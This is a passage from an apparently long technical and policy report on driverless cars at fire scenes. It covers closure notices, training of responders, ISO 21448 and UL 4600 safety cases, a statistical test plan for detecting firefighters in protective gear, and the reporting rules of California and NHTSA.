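Luttropp also asked for an automatic way to tell companies which places to avoid. A fire dispatcher's computer could send the address of each working fire to the company, which would mark the surrounding streets as closed so that its cars would leave the area or route around it. Waymo said in 2023 that it had such a system in Phoenix and was working on one for San Francisco. Cruise mentioned no plans for one.

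The notice has to arrive quickly. If robotaxis reach a street at random, with an average of T minutes between them, the chance that at least one arrives during a delay of t minutes is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T).

If one car passes every 20 minutes on average, a five-minute delay in issuing a notice of the fire gives a 22 percent chance that a car reaches the fire before the notice is issued. A one-minute delay reduces this to about 5 percent. The car must also receive the notice in time to turn off the road, so it still needs to be able to recognise a fire scene on its own.

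According to Nicholson and colleagues, San Francisco already publishes some of the necessary information, including text alerts about fires and standardised data on planned street closures. Planned closures are easier to handle because the city knows about them in advance, while a fire's location may be uncertain until a crew arrives. Cones and flares can mark the scene, but one senior officer objected that fire engine drivers can't be expected to place them at every fire for driverless cars.

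Apparently, no one has published a comparison of interference before and after a city introduced automatic notices. Such a comparison would be fairly simple if companies recorded how many scenes their cars entered, how many they avoided because of a notice, and how long each notice took to arrive.

### Training fire crews

Developers also train emergency crews to deal with their vehicles. Waymo told the San Diego council that it had trained nearly 300 local responders, according to KPBS. That figure doesn't measure whether they can now move a stopped car more quickly.

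San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that each company provided its own training, with no common standard, and that the training didn't address the problems crews were having. Cruise's 19-minute video repeatedly instructed crews to call a phone number, Mission Local reports. Fire crews may meet cars from several companies during one shift, so a common way to stop and move them would help.

Some of the methods crews used didn't work reliably. On 31 May 2023, an officer tried to stop a Cruise car by following instructions to move a device mounted in place of the passenger-side mirror. The car paused and displayed a message that it had reported a collision, then drove to within about half a metre of the fire engine's bumper and pulled alongside it. In June, a firefighter put a block under a Waymo car's wheel to protect a hose, but the car drove over the block and left.

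Training also takes crews' time, and fire departments generally argue that the companies should fix the cars instead. Nicholson and her colleagues wanted firefighters and police to help evaluate improvements, with the companies paying. Linda Lim, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, is now surveying emergency workers across the United States about their encounters with driverless vehicles. Police1's *Survey asks police, fire and EMS* says the answers could influence vehicle design and coordination with emergency services.

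## Deciding whether a system is ready and checking it in service

Before a developer's cars drive on roads where they could meet fire crews, an assessor should judge the claim that the cars stop reliably for people in unusual gear. The assessor may work for the developer, a regulator or an independent body. Two standards describe how to build and examine such a claim, but neither sets a maximum miss rate for firefighters.

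### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It does not address the performance limits of AI components (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). A detector can miss a kneeling firefighter while working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards from such functional insufficiencies, both in driverless vehicles and in emergency braking systems in ordinary cars.

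Suppose a developer's specification lists adults, children and cyclists but overlooks people in breathing apparatus. ISO 21448 would class this as an insufficiency of specification. The standard gives the example of a system that can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification left it out. If the specification includes people in breathing apparatus but the detector can't find them beyond 15 metres, the car has a performance insufficiency. In both cases the breathing apparatus is a triggering condition, which turns a hidden weakness into dangerous behaviour.

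The standard's definitions don't mention clothing, carried loads or emergency workers. But developers are supposed to look for triggering conditions, and they should be able to foresee that unusual dress or gear could be one. The US manual on traffic control, quoted in Nebraska DOT's *High Visibility Safety Apparel*, requires everyone working in a temporary traffic control zone, including emergency responders, to wear high-visibility clothing. Responders' clothing can differ from road workers'. A Class 2 garment for fire, police and medical crews needs 450 square inches of background fabric, compared with 775 for a road worker's, although both need the same amount of reflective material. Guidance from the US Forest Service on the manual's 2009 edition also describes separate options for firefighters.

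Other triggering conditions are less obvious. According to Wan's master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), no mature method exists for finding them systematically. An assessor should therefore ask how the developer drew up its list and whether any firefighters helped.

Koopman led the original drafting of UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, a written argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. The claim that a car stops for firefighters, for example, might depend on claims that it detects them in time, predicts their movements and brakes hard enough. UL 4600 gives long lists of hazards to consider but leaves the developer to choose the tests. A brief search found no public summary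 that shows whether those lists include turnout gear or carried loads.

California now asks for a safety case too, under *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026. The article requires a description of the case and its evidence, including evidence on the safety of the intended function, the subject of ISO 21448. A January 2026 draft of the companion rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes how a developer might explain its testing of known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Neither document sets a test for people in protective gear.

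The deployment rules also require 50,000 miles of testing on public roads for most vehicles, but this is a weak test of behaviour near firefighters. San Francisco's crews wrote roughly one report of interference per 67,000 miles in 2023. At that rate, a car would have almost an even chance of finishing its test miles without prompting a report.

Even if a developer excludes emergency scenes from its operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the car to drive, the car still has to recognise them to avoid them. Exclusion can work for snow, which forecasters usually predict, but a fire can start on any street. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare exceptions.

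The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles are more explicit about emergency workers than ISO's definitions are. The EU rules say a system may have to detect and respond to enforcement officers and emergency vehicles, among other things. An assessor would still have to decide what evidence is adequate to show that a system detects and responds to a firefighter on foot.

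### A test plan with 216 combinations

A plan for testing detection could start with these conditions.

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Gear or load | High-visibility vest; full reflective workwear; turnout gear; turnout gear with breathing apparatus; turnout gear with a ladder; ordinary clothes with a large box |
| Lighting | Daylight; night with street lighting; night beside a fire engine's flashing lights |
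| Posture | Standing; walking; kneeling; crawling |
| Distance | 15, 30 and 60 metres |

They make 6 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 216 combinations. Supporting a miss rate below 1 percent would take 299 independent encounters for each combination, or 64,584 in total. The plan leaves out smoke, spray and vehicle speed. Mobility Engineering's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach* identifies speed and lighting as two common limits on PAEB, but testing at three speeds would triple the total.

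Distance is the easiest factor to combine. A car that approaches from 60 metres passes through all three distances, so each approach can count once towards the claim for each distance. That leaves 72 combinations of gear, lighting and posture to test, which takes 21,528 approaches.

Pooling all 72 would save far more, but at a price. Suppose a detector misses half the people in one combination and nobody in the others. If the combinations are equally common, its overall miss rate is

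0.5 / 72 ≈ 0.7 percent.

The claim of a miss rate below 1 percent would be true, and the detector would have about a one in eight chance of completing 299 random approaches without a miss. But it would still have only a 50 percent chance of detecting a firefighter in the bad combination.

A reasonable compromise is to make 299 approaches for each kind of gear, spread evenly over the 12 combinations of lighting and posture. This takes 1,794 approaches and supports a separate claim for each kind of gear. Each of the 72 combinations would get about 25 approaches. If the detector misses nobody in those 25, the highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is

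1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11 percent.

Developers can then concentrate on the combinations where a miss is most likely and would do the most harm. They might rank them by

priority = frequency × likely miss rate × severity of harm.

The track tests suggest a high miss rate for reflective strips at night, and the research on hidden joints suggests the same for kneeling. If the 12 highest-ranked combinations get 299 approaches each and the other 60 get 25 each, testing takes 3,588 + 1,500 = 5,088 approaches, less than a twelfth of the original number. Some of the first ranking will be guesswork, so a low-ranked combination should move into the top group if the system misses someone in it.

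The developer should also record the same people in ordinary clothes, to separate the effect of the gear from that of darkness.

### Combining simulation, recordings and track runs

No single method can supply all this evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which combinations look weak, and how the software responds when someone steps in front of the car | The real miss rate, unless the simulated sensor data closely match real data |
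| Recordings | How often the detector finds real people in real gear | Whether the car would have stopped |
| Track runs | Whether the whole car stops in the situations tested | A low miss rate, unless there are hundreds of runs, or the response to situations nobody staged |

Because simulation is cheap, developers can start there, running thousands of variations and using the failures to improve the ranking. Recordings of real crews can then supply most of the 5,088 approaches, with different people, coats and locations to keep them reasonably independent. But replaying a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the software had braked, because a car that slowed earlier would have recorded different images from that point on.

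Track runs test everything from the sensors to the brakes, but each one takes time to set up. Engineers can choose a small set using combinatorial testing, a method in ISO 21448's bibliography. Pairing each of six kinds of gear with each of four postures takes 24 set-ups. Engineers can assign the lighting so that each kind of gear and each posture also appears in all three kinds of light. These set-ups cover every pair of conditions, but they could miss a failure that occurs only with a particular combination of three, such as a ladder, a kneeling person and flashing lights. Running each set-up ten times would make 240 runs, compared with 167 in the IIHS study.

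Success in simulation is weaker evidence than success with real firefighters. Before relying on a simulator, developers should recreate some of the track runs in it. If the simulated car first detects a person in turnout gear at 40 metres and the real car does so at 25, the simulator makes that gear too easy to detect. Its other results for turnout gear then need correcting before an assessor uses them as evidence.

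### Acceptance measures beyond the miss rate

A car can detect every firefighter and still endanger them, so the assessor needs measures besides detection. The developer should set a limit for each measure before testing, because it's tempting afterwards to choose a limit the car has met.

One measure is the distance at first stable detection. Stable could mean that the detector finds the person in at least three of five consecutive frames and then tracks them continuously. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. A minimum detection distance of 30 metres would leave another 0.7 seconds for the software to decide. Wet roads or higher speeds would need a longer distance.

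The car's speed when it reaches a person matters even if it doesn't hit anyone. A car that passes a firefighter at 50 km/h may avoid hitting her only because she stays still. The car should stop before reaching a firefighter in its lane, and should pass one working beside the lane slowly enough to stop if she steps backward into it. Under the same assumptions, a car at 15 km/h can stop in 2.7 metres.

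The assessor should measure clearance from the outermost part of the person or their load, such as the end of a ladder, and count each time the car crosses or stops on a hose. These tests suit driverless vehicles better than pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which only brakes in an emergency and leaves the route to the driver.

The last measure is how often the car stops needlessly, because a car could pass every other test by braking for anything that looks slightly like a person. ISO (2019), the predecessor of ISO 21448, includes a worked example of an acceptable false-alarm rate for automatic emergency braking. To support a claim of fewer than one needless stop per 1,000 hours, a car would have to drive about 3,000 hours without one. Some of that driving should be near cones, reflective signs and parked fire engines. For driverless cars, the developer should separately count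 stops that block a crew.

The hardest question is how strict the limits should be. ISO 21448 calls these limits acceptance criteria and suggests, as one example, deriving an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics. That is difficult here because there are no comparable figures for how often human drivers endanger or obstruct fire crews. Even a 1 percent miss rate could be too high. If a fleet with that rate met 10,000 firefighters on foot in a year and one in 100 was in a car's path, it would miss about one of those 100 people each year. These numbers are invented, but developers could replace them with figures from their own records.

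### Near misses, complaints and software changes

Tests before launch can't include every coat, street or fire. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on monitoring vehicles in service. To do this, the operator of a driverless fleet could save a recording whenever a car first detects a person in unusual gear less than 30 metres away, loses track of them, or passes close to them at more than 15 km/h.

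These triggers work only if the car detects the person at some point, so if it misses a firefighter completely, it won't save the recording. Developers can look for such cases by running a slower, more accurate detector over a random sample of recordings, including some from the times and places of known fire calls. They also need complaints from fire crews.

A complaint is most useful when the developer can match it to sensor data. The California DMV requires a recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of data from before a collision, and developers must preserve that data for three years. There is no similar requirement for near misses. If a fire captain takes a week to write a report, the developer may already have deleted the recording. Storing all data from cars that passed a working fire, and keeping it for, say, 60 days, would largely solve this.

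Service data can also show that a safety case was wrong. Suppose the tests supported a late-detection rate of 1 percent, but the fleet records 6 late detections in its first 200 encounters with people in gear. If the true rate were 1 percent, six or more late detections would occur less than 2 percent of the time. The developer should re-examine the claim and look for a cause, such as a local uniform that the tests didn't include.

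Each software update can change these results. A newly trained detector might find 12 people in the stored recordings whom the old one missed but miss 9 whom the old one found, and the totals would show only a net gain of three. Developers should therefore compare the two versions person by person, then repeat the most dangerous track runs and test the new detector on fresh recordings. Changing a camera, a lidar or the windscreen may require more retesting than a software update, because it alters the data the detector receives.

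The California DMV lists the changes that require approval of an amended application, including a new type of road, a larger area, a different vehicle model and a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher. Software updates are not on the list, so a company could apparently replace its pedestrian detector across the fleet without an amended application, unless the update also made one of the listed changes. The company remains responsible for validating the update.

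### What official reports capture and miss

Federal reporting rules apply only after a crash. NHTSA's Standing General Order, last amended in June 2025, covers driverless vehicles and cars whose driver assistance controls both steering and speed. It does not cover a collision in a car that has only pedestrian automatic emergency braking, even if the braking failed to respond to a road worker. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 927 crashes that companies reported in the 12 months before June. That count excludes incidents in which a driverless car blocked a crew or narrowly missed a firefighter.

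California requires the same crash reports and will keep requiring them if NHTSA cancels its order. Since April 2026 it has also required reports of immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or to drive it in person or remotely. The report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it interfered with an active emergency. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV previously learned of these stops only through social media and the news.

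The table shows which incidents a company running a commercial robotaxi service would have to report without a specific request.

| Incident | Federal crash report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits and injures a firefighter | Yes | Yes, the same report |
| The car blocks a fire engine until someone drives it away | No | Immobilisation report |
| The car stops in a fire scene, then leaves by itself | No | None |
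| The car passes close to a firefighter without slowing | No | None |
| The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there | No | None |

For example, the Cruise car that nearly hit a firefighter after waiting behind a fire chief's vehicle would probably not have counted as immobilised, because it drove away by itself.

California collects reports of hard braking, but only from vehicles with testing permits, and only on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts if the car slows by at least 3 m/s (11 km/h) and brakes harder than 5 m/s² for half a second. The company has to name the type of object that triggered the braking, so the reports could reveal needless stops for reflective signs or cones, but they won't reveal cases where a car failed to brake.

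The state has also stopped collecting disengagement reports, in which companies listed the times a test driver had to take over for safety. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a system failure. It is unclear whether this includes a test driver braking for a firefighter the car missed, because the rules define a system failure as a malfunction, and a car can miss someone through a functional insufficiency without malfunctioning.

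Other changes address problems that San Francisco's fire crews described in 2023. From July 2026, companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and be able to move a car as the crews direct. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, and one emergency dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Companies must also tell their cars to avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an electronic closure notice. If a robotaxi passes down a street every 20 minutes on average, there is still about a 10 percent chance that one will arrive during those two minutes.

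Since July, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for a priority review. The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. Most firefighters can't issue one, so a near miss at a fire may go unrecorded unless a police officer sees it.

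A fire department can still report the incident to the DMV, which can then ask the company for video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. This is probably the best official way to investigate a near miss in California, but it works only if the crew reports the incident and the company still has the data. The DMV can also restrict a permit without suspending it, for example by reducing the company's fleet or hours of operation.
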